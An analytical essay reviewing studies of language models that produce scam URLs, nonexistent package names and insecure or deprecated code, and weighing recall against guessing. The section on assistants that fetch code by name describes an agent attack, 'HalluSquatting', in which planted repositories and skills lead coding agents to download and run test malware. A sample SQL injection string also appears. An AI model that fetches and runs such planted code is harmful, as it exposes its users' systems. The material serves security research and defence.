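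Chen and colleagues suggest that OpenAI may train on more text about scams. That is possible, but outsiders can't check it, and OpenAI's models may just be more likely to write a specific address where others leave a placeholder. The newer models show no clear effect of training cutoff dates either. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash share a cutoff of January 2025, but on the 637 prompts that every model completed, Flash wrote a malicious address about twice as often as Pro.

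GPT-4o's answer to the Xotanex prompt is particularly hard to explain by recall. The prompt asks for the market's estimate of the probability that Trump would end the war in Ukraine within 90 days, a question that makes most sense around his return to office in January 2025. GPT-4o's training data had ended more than a year before, yet it wrote a malicious address for this prompt, as it did for every prompt in the benchmark. The site could have opened earlier and added the question later, so the timing strongly suggests but doesn't prove that GPT-4o did not recall the address. The domain's first registration date would settle whether it could have.

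Chen and colleagues say the 62 newly listed sites "lurked" in the models' memory for over a year, which assumes the models recalled them. Registration records for the domains would show how many existed when the models' training data ended.

Tests on Gemma 3, a family of open models from Google, give some support to the recall explanation. On the benchmark's 342 prompts that name an address, the versions with 4, 12 and 27 billion weights wrote a malicious address 156, 157 and 156 times, respectively. Size made almost no difference on these prompts, as one would expect if the models were copying.

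The smallest Gemma had a rate of 31% on the other 1,035 prompts, compared with about 40% for the two larger ones. Large models retain more obscure facts than small ones, so recall would produce a gap like this. But the smallest model also wrote shorter programs, and fewer of them contained any address. The rate was no higher at 27 billion weights than at 12 billion, which is a little surprising if recall explains the gap.

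Addresses that nobody could guess would be far better evidence of recall, for the same reason that "vegetative electron microscopy" was. A sample of the blocklist in the team's slides includes acces-blst.pages[.]dev, which drops one letter from "access" and a vowel from what was probably "blast". If a model wrote that address in answer to a prompt that didn't contain it, recall would be the only reasonable explanation. The team has published its prompts and results, so somebody could count the addresses that can't be built from words in the prompt.

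Researchers could also run a control in which they replace each scam brand with an invented name of the same style and measure how often the models still produce an address made from that name and a common ending. If the models did so nearly every time, contaminated training data would not be needed to explain the addresses they produce for real scams.

### Agreement between companies

Chen and colleagues also cite the overlap between models as evidence of contamination. The outputs of all four models in the main audit had 2,029 malicious domains in common, nearly 60% of the average model's total. GPT-4o shared 2,726 domains with GPT-4o-mini, from the same company, and almost as many (2,689) with DeepSeek's model. The team reasons that because the three companies collected their training data separately, they must have picked up the same scam domains from the public web.

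However, the models also shared the same prompts, and the count includes domains that the prompts named. Four models will give the same domain if they all copy it from the prompt or all add ".com" to the same brand name.

Full addresses overlapped much less than domains. The four models had 1,119 malicious addresses in common, while GPT-4o wrote 4,713 that no other model did. If the models had memorised the same scam documentation, they should often agree on the whole address. Agreement on the domain but not the rest looks more like separate guesses from the same prompt.

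This doesn't rule out recall. A fake travel agency or online shop usually has no programming interface, so there is no full endpoint for a model to memorize. A model that recalled the domain from training would still have to make up the rest of the address, and the result would look the same.

In answer to prompts that named no address, the models wrote 1,853 malicious domains, of which 1,105 were missing from the original blocklists. The team takes this to show that the models go beyond the scams that the audit started from. The models may have recalled other scams from training, but a scam often uses several similar domains, and a guess based on its brand can match one that the blocklists lack.

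Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, showed in *Phantom Squatting* (2026) that different models can give the same scam domain before the scam exists. The researchers asked two small, cheap models from different providers for the web addresses of 913 brands. They put the unregistered domains from the answers on a watchlist and waited to see whether anyone bought them.

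On 8 March 2026, both models produced addresses on an unregistered domain that resembled the name of a national postal service's online marketplace, even with randomness turned almost off. On 31 March, a criminal registered the domain and put up a copy of the marketplace that stole payment details. In another case, a fake postal app appeared on a domain that the models had produced 51 days earlier.

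The models can't have learned these domains from the scammers' pages, because no such pages existed. They presumably gave the same domains because both had learned about the genuine postal service and how companies name their websites. Agreement between different companies' models is therefore weak evidence of shared contamination when a domain is easy to guess, as it is from most of the sample prompts in Scam2Prompt.

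Some of Unit 42's further claims are doubtful. The researchers write that criminals are exploiting the domain names that models guess, but a criminal can think of such a name without a model. The watchlist grew to about 250,000 domains, and dishonest people would have bought a few of them anyway.

The report also treats the models' release dates as proof that they hadn't learned any of the malicious domains in training. One of its examples, a fake site for a bank in the United Arab Emirates, dates from 1 April 2025, and one of the two models came out that June. That model's training data probably ended before April, but the release date alone doesn't prove that.

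### Login pages of real brands

In 2025, the security company Netcraft ran a simpler test, reported in *Large Language Models (LLMs) Are Falling for Phishing Scams*. Its researchers asked OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models where to log in to the websites of 50 brands. They phrased the questions as an ordinary customer might, for example by saying they had lost a bookmark. Unlike Chen and colleagues, they asked only about genuine companies, so nothing in the questions pointed towards a scam.

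The answers contained 131 different hostnames (full site names) on 97 domains. The right company owned 64 of the domains. Another 28 were unregistered, parked (registered but with no site built) or otherwise empty, and 5 belonged to unrelated but legitimate businesses.

The model more likely composed these addresses than copied them from contaminated data. An unregistered domain has no login page for a crawler to collect, and people would probably have little reason to write a false page about one. However, Netcraft doesn't say how many of the 28 domains were unregistered. Some of the parked or empty ones may once have belonged to the brand, in which case the model could have recalled an outdated address.

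Credit unions, regional banks and medium-sized platforms fared worse than global companies. Netcraft attributes this to their appearing less often in training data, which fits the theory that models guess most about facts they have seldom seen. The cause in these cases is missing data, so removing scam pages from the training set would not fix it.

Netcraft's 34% is a share of distinct domains, and it counts a domain that came up once the same as one that came up in every round. The company says that more than one in three users could be sent to the wrong site, but the share would be far lower if the models usually gave the right address and only occasionally a wrong one. Security Boulevard's *Report Finds LLMs Are Prone to Be Exploited by Phishing Campaigns* (2025) repeats the 34% as a share of the 131 hostnames, although Netcraft's breakdown is of the 97 domains.

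Netcraft's follow-up, *Threat Actors are Finding Their Way into Your AI Summaries* (2026), reports a different test, in which researchers questioned assistants that search the web. Of the responses, 1.7% contained a link to a live malicious site. Netcraft attributes these links mainly to retrieval.

Unit 42's study is closer to a large-scale version of the 2025 test, with 685,339 prompts and about 2.1 million different addresses. Services flagged only 0.61% of the addresses as malicious, compared with 12% to 14% in Scam2Prompt's runs with added randomness. The two studies count addresses differently, and Unit 42 also wrote its prompts to provoke errors, so neither figure shows how often this happens in everyday use. Still, the roughly twentyfold gap suggests that much of the danger in Scam2Prompt comes from asking about scams.

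Contamination by real scam addresses is still plausible, and it could spread through the work of honest developers. Netcraft found at least five developers who had copied code containing the solanaapis endpoint from the Solana theft into their own public projects. A crawler that skipped the thief's repositories could still collect the address from one of these projects. Neither Netcraft nor Chen and colleagues have shown how often this happens, or which of the addresses in the audit reached a model this way.

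The login tests also reveal an error that Scam2Prompt misses. More than a third of the addresses in Unit 42's study led to no working site. Chen and colleagues' audit would normally count a program with such an address as harmless, because the checking services have nothing to flag. But if someone buys the domain, the program will send its data to the new owner without any change to the code or the model.

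## Tests for software packages that do not exist

Package names are easier to study than web addresses, because npm and PyPI publish the names of their packages and record when each one first appeared. A researcher can ask a model for code, look up every package it recommends and count those that did not exist when the model answered. Researchers call these package hallucinations. *Importing Phantoms* (2025) also applies the term to packages first registered after the model's knowledge cutoff.

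### How an invented name becomes an attack

When a developer types "pip install" and a package name, the computer downloads whatever package PyPI holds under that name. If nobody has published one, the developer just gets an error message, but if an attacker has, the package can run its code as soon as it installs.

Trend Micro's *Slopsquatting* gives an example in which a program from ChatGPT crashed and the assistant recommended installing "starlette-reverse-proxy" to fix it. Starlette is a real toolkit for web services and a reverse proxy is a common type of server, so the name sounds plausible, but PyPI had no such package.

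Attackers have long registered misspellings of popular package names and waited for someone to mistype, which is known as typosquatting. In slopsquatting, the attacker registers a made-up package name that models generate. Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, notes that anyone with an email address can upload a package to npm or PyPI and that neither registry reviews first uploads. The attacker's main expense is querying models to collect these names, which Churilov puts at about $1,160 for nearly 200,000 answers.

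### The first large measurement

Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2024) tested 16 models in *We Have a Package for You!*, which they presented at the USENIX Security Symposium in 2025. They used two sets of requests for Python and JavaScript code. One set came from popular questions on Stack Overflow, a help site for programmers. They made the other by giving a Llama 2 model descriptions of the most downloaded packages and having it write a request to match each one.

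The models wrote 576,000 code samples and recommended 2.23 million packages, of which 440,445 (19.7%) didn't exist. Only 7% of the output contained an install command, so this doesn't mean that a fifth of the programs would have installed something dangerous. The team collected the other names by giving each model its own code, or the original request, and asking which packages were needed, as a developer might after an error message.

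The commercial models, all from OpenAI, invented 5.2% of the packages they recommended, compared with 21.7% for the open models. GPT-4 Turbo had the lowest rate, 3.59%, while the best open model, a small one from DeepSeek, had 13.63%. The gap is weak evidence about the effect of openness itself, because the open models were probably also much smaller than OpenAI's. Most had 34 billion weights or fewer, and the team ran them in compressed form.

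Spracklen and colleagues also looked at where the invented names came from. Only 133 of 76,489 invented Python names belonged to packages that had been on PyPI between 2020 and 2022 and had since disappeared, so the models rarely seem to have been recalling packages that once existed. Another 8.7% were names of real JavaScript packages. Nearly half differed from the closest real Python name by at least six single-character changes, too many for a typo.

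Composition fits these results best, but a registry can't show what was in the training text. Charlie Eriksen's *npx Confusion* reports that the official instructions for MikroORM, a database tool, named a package nobody had published. A model that repeats such a name is recalling somebody's mistake, but a registry check would count the name as invented.

### Why repetition matters more than the rate

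Suppose 1,000 developers ask a language model for the same kind of program and 200 of them get an invented package name. An attacker who registers one of those names can reach all 200 developers if the names are identical, but only one if they are all different. The attacker therefore cares about the probability that the model invents one particular name, which can be tiny even when the model often invents names.

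The 440,445 invented packages in the main test had 205,474 different names, so each name appeared about twice on average. Most of those names would have been useless to an attacker. To find out whether some came up reliably, Spracklen and colleagues took 500 prompts that had produced an invented name and ran each ten more times. The same name came back in all ten reruns for 43% of the prompts and in none for 39%.

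The team also restricted the models to their more probable next tokens, but this didn't reduce how often they invented package names. An invented name is therefore often the model's most probable answer, which explains why the same name recurs so reliably.

But the reruns used identical wording, and developers phrase the same request in many ways. *WildCode Revisited* (2025), a study of code from real chatbot conversations, suggests that newer models invent fewer names and that most of these appear only once. Every module that appeared in hundreds of code snippets was real. An attacker who relied on the 43% figure would probably find fewer repeated names than expected.

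In Spracklen's study, 81% of the invented package names were unique to the model that produced them, so an attacker would usually have needed to know which model the victim used.

### Rates in 2026

Churilov, an independent researcher, gave the same requests to five newer models in April 2026 and checked the package names in their answers against the live registries that November. The resulting preprint has the best available figures for recent models.

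| Model | Invented share of package mentions | Answers with an invented package |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.63% | 2.34% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.09% | 2.75% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.77% | 3.39% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 4.80% | 2.66% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 5.02% | 2.15% |

These rates are about the same as those of OpenAI's models two years earlier, but DeepSeek's open model has caught up with the commercial ones. The comparison is loose because Churilov took names from install commands and import statements, whereas Spracklen's team mostly asked the models to list packages. GPT-5.4-mini has a low share of answers with an invented package partly because it refused or gave no usable code for 31.5% of the requests.

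Small models still do much worse. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) reports a package hallucination rate of 24.7% in Python across eight models. For one of them, a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters, nearly half of the recommended packages did not exist.

These numbers depend on what the researchers count as an invented package. The 24.7% would have been 32.3% if the study had counted modules that come with Python and need no installation. Churilov's rates fell by about a fifth between versions of the paper, mainly because earlier versions had treated correct import statements as errors when the name a program imports differed from the name of the package that provides it.

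Published examples of invented package names can also be wrong. Schipper (2026), in *Slopsquatting*, looked up four names that a paper from August 2026 had listed as invented, and all four were on PyPI. One of them, "tabula", formats text tables and was last released in 2012. A developer who wants to extract tables from PDF files needs "tabula-py". A model that recommends "tabula" for this is wrong, but a slopsquatter can't register the name because it is already taken.

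Churilov asked each model each question only once, so the study doesn't measure how often a model repeats an invented name when asked the same question again. All five newer models invented the same 104 names, which made up less than 5% of the distinct invented names but 42% of all mentions of nonexistent packages. An attacker could reach users of several companies' models by registering one of these names.

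The registries' rules prevent outsiders from registering some of the shared names. When Churilov sent an earlier, longer list to PyPI's security team and the security company Socket, they judged that outsiders could register 53 of the names.

None of these tests gave the models a search tool, and Churilov's test covers only a few of the models in use. There seem to be no comparable tests of the leading models released since April 2026.

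### An empty package with thousands of downloads

The measurements don't show whether anyone follows the models' recommendations. Bar Lanyado, a researcher at Lasso Security, tested this with an invented package name that models often gave. According to SecurityWeek, he had asked four models more than 40,000 "how to" questions and repeated some of them to see which invented names recurred.

Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, has a tool called huggingface-cli. Developers get it by installing "huggingface_hub[cli]", but models generated instructions to install "huggingface-cli", which did not exist on PyPI. Lanyado published an empty package under that name. Willison reports in *Diving Deeper into AI Package Hallucinations* that it had 30,000 downloads in three months, while *Hallucination Creates Security Holes* reports more than 15,000 between December 2023 and March 2024.

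Automated scanners also download new packages, so Lanyado uploaded a second package with a nonsense name for comparison. The downloads beyond that baseline can't all be attributed to chatbots, because a person who knows the tool as huggingface-cli could easily guess that the package has the same name. *Hallucination Creates Security Holes* notes that nobody knows how many downloads came from generated code.

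The name had also appeared in published instructions. The Chinese company Alibaba told users of its GraphTranslator software to install huggingface-cli, according to a report by The Register, a copy of which is in the AI Incident Database. Lanyado believed that Alibaba had got the name from a model. This is plausible, but Alibaba's programmers could have made the same mistake on their own.

This case is also a poor example of pure invention, because "huggingface-cli" appeared in genuine documentation as a command and the models reused it as a package name.

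### Assistants that fetch code by name

Lanyado's experiment needed a person to run the install command, but AI agents, which are programs that let a model carry out tasks by itself, can run such commands without one. In *Beware of Agentic Botnets* (2026), Spira, Cohen and colleagues from Tel Aviv University, the Technion and the software company Intuit tested how easily an attacker could exploit this. Their attack, which they call "HalluSquatting", uses the names of code repositories and "skills" (files of instructions that an agent follows to do a task) instead of package names.

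GitHub identifies a repository by its owner and name, as in kavishdevar/librepods. A user who tells an assistant to "clone librepods" (download a copy of it) leaves out the owner, so the model has to supply it. The team asked six models, without tools, for the commands to download ten popular repositories from 2025. The models got the owner wrong 92.4% of the time, compared with 0.9% for five famous repositories from 2013 to 2018.

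The models guessed where they had little or no data, as they did with the login pages of small banks. In 27% of the answers about recent repositories, the model gave an owner's name that anybody could still register on GitHub. Often it gave the repository's name as the owner's name too, as in librepods/librepods, so an attacker could predict the mistake without asking a model.

Web search prevented most of these errors. In one set of tests, the coding assistant Cursor CLI gave the correct download command 93.4% of the time when it searched first and a wrong one 99.1% of the time when it didn't. It skipped the search in about a third of the runs. Whether it searched depended on the model and the wording of the request.

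To test skills, the researchers used OpenClaw, a personal assistant that installs skills from an online marketplace called ClawHub, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as its model. They asked it to install 14 skills, ten times each. In 127 of the 140 attempts, it chose an unclaimed name that anyone could register. It did so every time for ten of the skills, which is where the "up to 100%" in the paper's abstract comes from. The researchers had picked the 14 skills because their names were easy to get wrong, so the figure doesn't apply to skills in general.

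One of the skills was "skill-vetter", the second most downloaded on ClawHub. Four models shortened the name to "vetter" in 38 of 40 attempts. Spira and colleagues blame ClawHub's own installation guide, which the assistant reads before each request. The guide repeats the word "skill" so often that the models seem to treat it as filler and drop it. If so, a genuine document with no false statements can cause a model to produce a wrong name.

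The researchers then registered the wrong names and added instructions to run a test script that imitated malware. The table shows how often each assistant fetched the planted repository or skill and how often it then ran the code.

| Assistant | Model | Fetched the planted item | Ran the code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor | Sonnet 4.5 | 7 of 20 | 5 of 20 |
| Cursor CLI | Grok Code | 17 of 20 | 6 of 20 |
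| Gemini CLI | Gemini 2.5 | 10 of 20 | 4 of 20 |
| Windsurf | SWE-1.5 | 20 of 20 | 13 of 20 |
| Copilot Chat | GPT-4.1 | 7 of 20 | 7 of 20 |
| Cline | KAT-Coder-Pro V1 | 11 of 20 | 9 of 20 |
| OpenClaw | GPT-5.4 Codex | 10 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| OpenClaw | Sonnet 4.6 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| OpenClaw | Opus 4.6 | 8 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| ZeroClaw | Sonnet 4.6 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| NanoClaw | Sonnet 4.6 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

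The first six rows all come from requests for librepods, which the team chose as its case study. They show that the whole attack works on several products, but not how often it would work with other repositories. Some assistants ran the code only after the user asked a harmless follow-up question, such as how to start the program.

### When an invention becomes data

When a model first invents a package name, it composes the name itself rather than repeating it from contaminated data. The name becomes contamination once somebody publishes a file that presents it as a real package and other models read that file. This seems to have happened with "react-codeshift", which Eriksen investigated for the security company Aikido.

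The name react-codeshift combines the names of two real tools for rewriting old code, jscodeshift and react-codemod. Eriksen's *Agent Skills Are Spreading Hallucinated npx Commands* traces it to a change to a GitHub repository on 17 October 2025 that added 47 machine-written skills, apparently without human review. At least two of the skills contained instructions for agents to run react-codeshift with npx, a command that downloads an npm package and runs it in one step.

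Other users copied the files, mostly by making forks, which are complete copies of a repository. One user put them into more than 30 repositories, and somebody translated the files into Japanese. The name was in 237 repositories by the time Eriksen registered it on 14 January 2026. Eriksen found no major project among them, so the name had less reach than one would expect from that number.

Eriksen's empty package had about 74 downloads on the first day and then 4, 1, 3, 1 and 3 on the following days. In his experience, a package that nobody wants gets 60 to 100 downloads from scanners and registry copies on its first day and none afterwards. He concludes that the later downloads came from agents following the skill files. That is a reasonable guess, but a person running the command by hand would add to the download count in the same way.

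| Link in the chain | Status | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| A model made up the name | Inferred | The name blends two real ones, and a model appears to have written the skills, but no record of the conversation is public |
| The name entered a public file | Observed | The change of 17 October 2025 |
| People copied the file | Observed | 237 repositories, mostly forks |
| Agents read the file and tried to install the package | Inferred | A few downloads a day after the first |
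| Later models learned the name in training | Untested | Crawlers could have collected the files |

If agents did install the package, they got the bad name through retrieval, because an agent loads a skill file when it needs it. The name started as a mistake in one answer and became an instruction to every agent that used the skill.

To test the last link, researchers could switch off search and ask models with knowledge cutoffs before and after October 2025 for the same kind of code. If only the later models produced react-codeshift, they probably learned it from the copied files. The test gets harder with time because new models could learn the correction as well as the false instruction. Articles about the case, including The Hacker News' *Fake Python Spellchecker Packages on PyPI Delivered Hidden Remote Access Trojan* (2026), now describe the name as fictitious.

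Human authors can start the same chain, as MikroORM's instructions did. Unclaimed package names also appear in llms.txt files, which website owners write for models to read.

### Malicious uses

Lanyado, Eriksen and Spira's team all registered names to demonstrate the danger. The evidence that criminals do the same is much thinner.

The most prominent candidate is PhantomRaven, a campaign that put malicious packages on npm. According to Endor Labs, the campaign began in August 2025 and had 126 packages with more than 86,000 downloads when Koi Security disclosed it on 29 October. The packages collected email addresses and information about the systems that developers use to build software.

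The malware is well documented, but its link to language models is not. The Hacker News (2025) reports Koi Security's claim that the attacker chose names that models tend to invent. Supporting that claim would require evidence that models produced the names before the packages appeared. Infosecurity Magazine's *Npm Malware Uses Invisible Dependencies to Infect Dozens of Packages* also describes the names as typosquats, which could fool a developer who never used a chatbot. As with huggingface-cli, the download figure doesn't show how many people a model sent to the packages.

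Churilov reports one case in which a model invented an npm package name in April 2026 and somebody later published malware under that name. npm removed the malware, and there is no known victim. The attacker may have got the name from a model or thought of it independently.

That package was one of 25 that people registered within about six months under the study's 2,282 invented names. Churilov did not inspect the contents of most of these packages, and some may belong to researchers or to people protecting the names. The list of 104 shared names was publicly available by mistake for most of that period, but only one of those names was registered, and its package was empty. The sample is too small to rule out a modest effect of the list's exposure on registrations, since it could reliably detect only a rise in the registration rate from 1% to about 10%.

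The models also recommended at least 23 names that had belonged to malicious packages before Churilov's test, although the registries had removed the malware. The models may have reproduced these names from their training data instead of inventing them. A malicious package has a page on the registry and often a description that makes it look useful, and a crawler could have collected either before the registry took the package down.

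## Insecure and outdated code in training sets and in generated code

Ordinary programming mistakes can remain in circulation after they are corrected, just as a malicious package's description can remain after the package is gone. When developers fix a security flaw in their project, other projects that copied the faulty file earlier often still contain it, and a crawler can collect it from there.

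Insecure code is harder to spot than an invented package name because it usually does what the user asked for. Suppose a website looks up its users by name in a database. A programmer can write the query in Python by joining pieces of text:

```python
cursor.execute("SELECT * FROM users WHERE name = '" + name + "'")
```

If a visitor enters `x' OR '1'='1` as a name, the first quotation mark ends the name early and the database reads the rest as part of the command. Because 1 always equals 1, the query returns every user's record. Programmers call this SQL injection, after the language of the query. The safe form puts a placeholder in the query and passes the name separately, so the database treats anything the visitor types as a name:

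```python
cursor.execute("SELECT * FROM users WHERE name = ?", (name,))
```

Both versions work for an ordinary name, so a developer who only checks that the program runs will not notice the difference.

### Fixed files that stay in training sets

In *Cracks in The Stack*, Jahanshahi and Mockus (2025) studied The Stack v2, an open collection of 583 million distinct source code files for training language models. They looked for files that somebody had since corrected.

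Git, which most projects use to record changes, gives each version of a file a fingerprint calculated from its contents, so identical files have the same fingerprint even in different projects. The researchers looked up the fingerprints of files in The Stack in World of Code, an archive with the history of nearly all public open-source projects. If any project had later changed the same file, they could find the newer version and the programmer's note about the change. They counted the change as a fix if the note contained a word such as "fix", "bug" or "error".

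In a random sample, 17.3% of the files had a newer version, and about 17% of those had been superseded by a fix. That is about 3% of the whole collection, or about 17 million files. The most heavily filtered edition of The Stack, with 87 million files, had about half that share.

Jahanshahi and Mockus then searched the whole filtered edition for files later changed by fixes whose notes included a CVE number, the public identifier of a known vulnerability. They found 19,944 such files, about one in 4,400, and 6,947 different CVE numbers. The count omits fixes with no CVE number in their notes. It may also include harmless files, because programmers often change other files when they fix a vulnerability.

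The newer versions were already available when the dataset was built in 2024, and half of the changes dated from June 2020 or earlier. The old files remain because fixing a file in one project doesn't change its copies in others, and about 15% of the files in the full collection had copies in more than one project. Removing duplicates doesn't reliably solve this, because the old and new versions have different fingerprints, and a filter that keeps one of two similar files may keep the faulty one.

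The method can't assess the 58% of files that nobody ever changed. Jahanshahi and Mockus suspect that much of this code was little used and is of poor quality, but they have no direct evidence. They also didn't test whether the faulty files affect what a model writes.

### Flaws that automated checkers find

A static analyser, a program that searches code for suspicious patterns without running it, can find flaws that nobody has fixed yet. In *Quality In, Quality Out*, Improta, Tufano and colleagues (2025) ran one called Semgrep on 4.4 million Python functions from the first version of The Stack. It flagged 5% of them, but more than half of the problems were lapses in good practice, such as opening a file without stating its text encoding. Only a fifth of the flagged functions, or about 1% of the total, had a security problem. SQL injection was among the most common security problems.

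Xia and Alalfi (2025), in *Taught by the Flawed*, found security problems in 6% of a smaller collection of 113,811 Python functions, using Bandit, an analyser that looks only for such problems. Some of the difference arises because the tools classify problems differently. Bandit treats a web request without a time limit as a security problem, while Semgrep files it under good practice. An earlier study that Improta and colleagues discuss reported problems in 39% to 97% of functions, mostly because its analyser flagged indentation and long lines.

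Such figures are therefore hard to interpret without the list of rules used to produce them. Improta and colleagues checked 400 of Semgrep's warnings by hand and agreed with nearly 98%, so false alarms had little effect on their count. They didn't measure how many flaws Semgrep missed.

### From Copilot to coding agents

*Asleep at the Keyboard?* (Pearce et al., 2021) was the first well-known measurement of security flaws in generated code. According to *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on the use of AI in software development, Pearce and colleagues gave the coding assistant GitHub Copilot tasks based on the most dangerous common types of flaw, and roughly 40% of the programs it wrote were vulnerable. They chose tasks in which a flaw was likely, so the figure does not estimate how often Copilot's code is vulnerable in general.

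More recent tests run each program and attack it. *BaxBench* (Vero, Mündler and colleagues, 2025) asked 11 models to build 28 web services, such as a message board and a calculator, from written specifications, using each of 14 programming frameworks. The researchers then checked whether each service worked and tried to break into it. OpenAI's o1 had the highest rate of working programs, 60%, but o3-mini had the highest rate of programs that worked and withstood every attack, 35%. About half of the working programs were open to attack.

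A successful attack proves that a program is insecure, but a program that withstands the attacks may have other flaws. The rates of secure code in these tests are therefore upper limits.

In *Last Secure Code Benchmark*, Wu, Ge and colleagues (2026) tested six newer models as agents that could build and test their own code. They removed the code around each of 150 real vulnerabilities and asked the agents to rewrite it, whether it was a function, a whole file or a large part of the project. The instructions described what the code should do but did not mention security. The agents produced working code in 73.6% to 91.3% of the tasks, but the best result for code that was both working and secure was 25.1%, by Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. At least about two-thirds of each agent's working programs therefore failed the security tests.

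Wu and colleagues built their tasks from places where a human programmer had already made a mistake, and they favoured vulnerabilities that had needed long fixes. The figures of 35% in 2025 and 25% in 2026 therefore don't show that models have got worse.

The security company Endor Labs provides better evidence about progress, having tested successive models on similar tasks from real projects. In April 2026, the top score for working, secure code in its *AI Coding Agent Security Benchmark* was 24.0%, achieved by GPT-5.5 in the coding tool Cursor. In September, *GPT-6 Astra on Codex* (Compagna, 2026) reported the company's results for newer models. The last column of the table is derived from the other two.

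| Model | Working code | Working and secure code | Insecure share of working code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 87.2% | 36.9% | 58% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 82.1% | 34.1% | 58% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 73.7% | 32.4% | 56% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 67.6% | 20.1% | 70% |

The agents scored poorly even with instructions to follow good security practice, though the best score rose by about half in five months. Endor Labs, which ran the tests, sells security products, and nobody seems to have repeated the tests independently.

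Endor Labs deducts a point when an agent gets the answer by finding or remembering the project's real fix. It deducted 38 points from Claude Opus 5, 17 from Fable 5.1 and none from Astra. The penalized agents may have recalled the secure code from training, or found it in the project's history or on the web. Astra ran in a tool that blocks access to those sources, so its lack of deductions is not good evidence that it remembers less.

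### Functions with newer replacements

Outdated code is a separate problem from insecure code. Developers of software libraries regularly replace old functions. They usually "deprecate" a function before removing it, which means they advise people to stop using it. Code that uses a deprecated function may work for years and then fail after an update.

In August 2019, for example, the developers of PyTorch, a machine-learning library, deprecated the function torch.gels in favour of torch.lstsq. In June 2021 they deprecated torch.lstsq in favour of torch.linalg.lstsq.

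If a library's developers replace a function after a model's knowledge cutoff, the training data contains only the old name. If they replace it shortly before the cutoff, the data contains years of code with the old name and a few months of code with the new one. A model that reproduces these frequencies will nearly always suggest the old name, even though the announcement of the change is also in the data. The new name spreads slowly because most programmers leave working code alone. *LLMs Meet Library Evolution* (Wang, Huang et al., 2024) cites an earlier study in which programmers eventually updated only 22% of outdated uses.

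Wang and colleagues measured how often models suggest deprecated functions. They collected 145 pairs of old and new functions from eight Python libraries and found 28,125 pieces of public code that used one or the other. They cut each piece off just before the line containing the function and asked seven models to write the next line.

When models suggested either a deprecated function or its replacement, they chose the deprecated one 25% to 37% of the time. This rate depended heavily on the surrounding code. It was 70% to 90% in code whose author had used the deprecated function, compared with 9% to 18% where the author had used the replacement.

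The overall rate of 25% to 37% partly reflects the choice of code samples. About a third came from authors who had used the old function, and the models mostly made the same choice as the author, so more up-to-date samples would have lowered the rate. In most cases the models suggested neither the old function nor its replacement, so deprecated functions appeared in only about 3% to 8% of all completions.

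The surrounding code could indicate which function to use because old functions tend to appear with other old functions and with different variable names. This clue is weak when developers move a function without changing how it works, as they did with torch.lstsq. For PyTorch, most models used the deprecated function 50% to 70% of the time, compared with less than 25% for TensorFlow, another machine-learning library. But the similarity between old and new code doesn't fully explain these rates, because it was lowest for the charting library seaborn, where models still used the old function 20% to 60% of the time.

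Memorization may exaggerate the effect of the surrounding code, because the samples came from public projects and the models may have seen some of them in training with the original next line. Researchers could separate the two effects by writing new code in the old and new styles and running the same test.

All seven models are old. The version of GPT-3.5, for example, dates from January 2024. A current agent can run its code, read the library's warning about a deprecated function and correct itself. But the result for outdated code probably still matters to anyone who uses a model to extend an old project, because the existing code will steer the model towards old functions.

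### Does flawed training code cause flawed output?

It is plausible that a model trained on public code reproduces the insecurity of that code, but measurements of training sets and of generated code don't establish it. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* states it as fact, and many other papers assume it.

About 1% of the functions in The Stack had a security problem that Semgrep could find, while about half of the working programs that models wrote for BaxBench were open to attack. These two rates can't be compared to judge whether models write less secure code than they learned from. Most functions in a training set never handle a password or a database, so they can't contain flaws such as SQL injection. The benchmarks include only tasks in which a serious flaw is possible.

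A fair comparison would take only the functions in the training data that build a database query from user input and count how many do it by joining strings, which is insecure. If 60% did, a model that reproduced these frequencies would join strings in 60% of the queries of this kind that it wrote, even if only one in a thousand functions in the training data built such a query. The studies of training sets don't report this percentage.

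Experiments that change the training data are more informative. Improta and colleagues fine-tuned a small DeepSeek model with 1.3 billion weights on their 4.4 million functions. They also fine-tuned a second copy of the original model on the same data, minus the functions that had syntax errors or that Semgrep had flagged. Each version wrote code for the same 551,641 functions, and Semgrep checked the results. The numbers of problems in the table are calculated from the paper's totals and percentages.

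| | Original model | Fine-tuned on all functions | Fine-tuned on cleaned functions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functions with a flagged problem | 7.1% | 5.9% | 2.2% |
| Security problems | about 5,100 | about 5,000 | about 2,800 |
| Maintainability problems | about 27,800 | about 47,900 | about 13,800 |
| Standard programming exercises solved | 39% | 51% | 50% |

Cleaning the data cut the share of flawed functions by nearly two-thirds without making the model noticeably worse at programming. This is the best evidence that naturally occurring flaws in training data cause flaws in output, because the two fine-tuned models differed only in their data.

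The headline figure overstates the effect on security. Security problems fell by 45%, but about two-thirds of the total reduction came from maintainability problems, such as pointless "if" statements. Some of the security problems also may not have mattered much. In the paper's example, a model used MD5, an outdated method of scrambling data, to make a vehicle listing's identifier, which may not need to be secure.

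The team used Semgrep both to clean the training data and to grade the output. The model trained on the cleaned data learned to avoid patterns that Semgrep recognises, but it could still have written just as many flaws of other kinds. Attacking the generated code, as BaxBench does, would be a better test. The team also trained each version only once, so it is unclear how much the results would vary between runs.

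About 5% of the training functions had a problem, as did about 6% of the functions generated by the model trained on them, but the kinds of problem differed. Maintainability problems made up about 20% of the problems in the training data and 65% of those in the output. Syntax errors rose from less than 1% of functions to 7%. Improta and colleagues attribute these increases to mistakes that models make by themselves, so the similar totals seem to be a coincidence rather than a result of copying.

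Xia and Alalfi ran a smaller experiment of the same type and tested each model on five requests. Most of the code the models wrote didn't work, and only one request allowed a comparison. For that request, the model trained on all the data built a database query by joining strings, while the model trained on cleaned data used placeholders. The researchers call the evidence weak.

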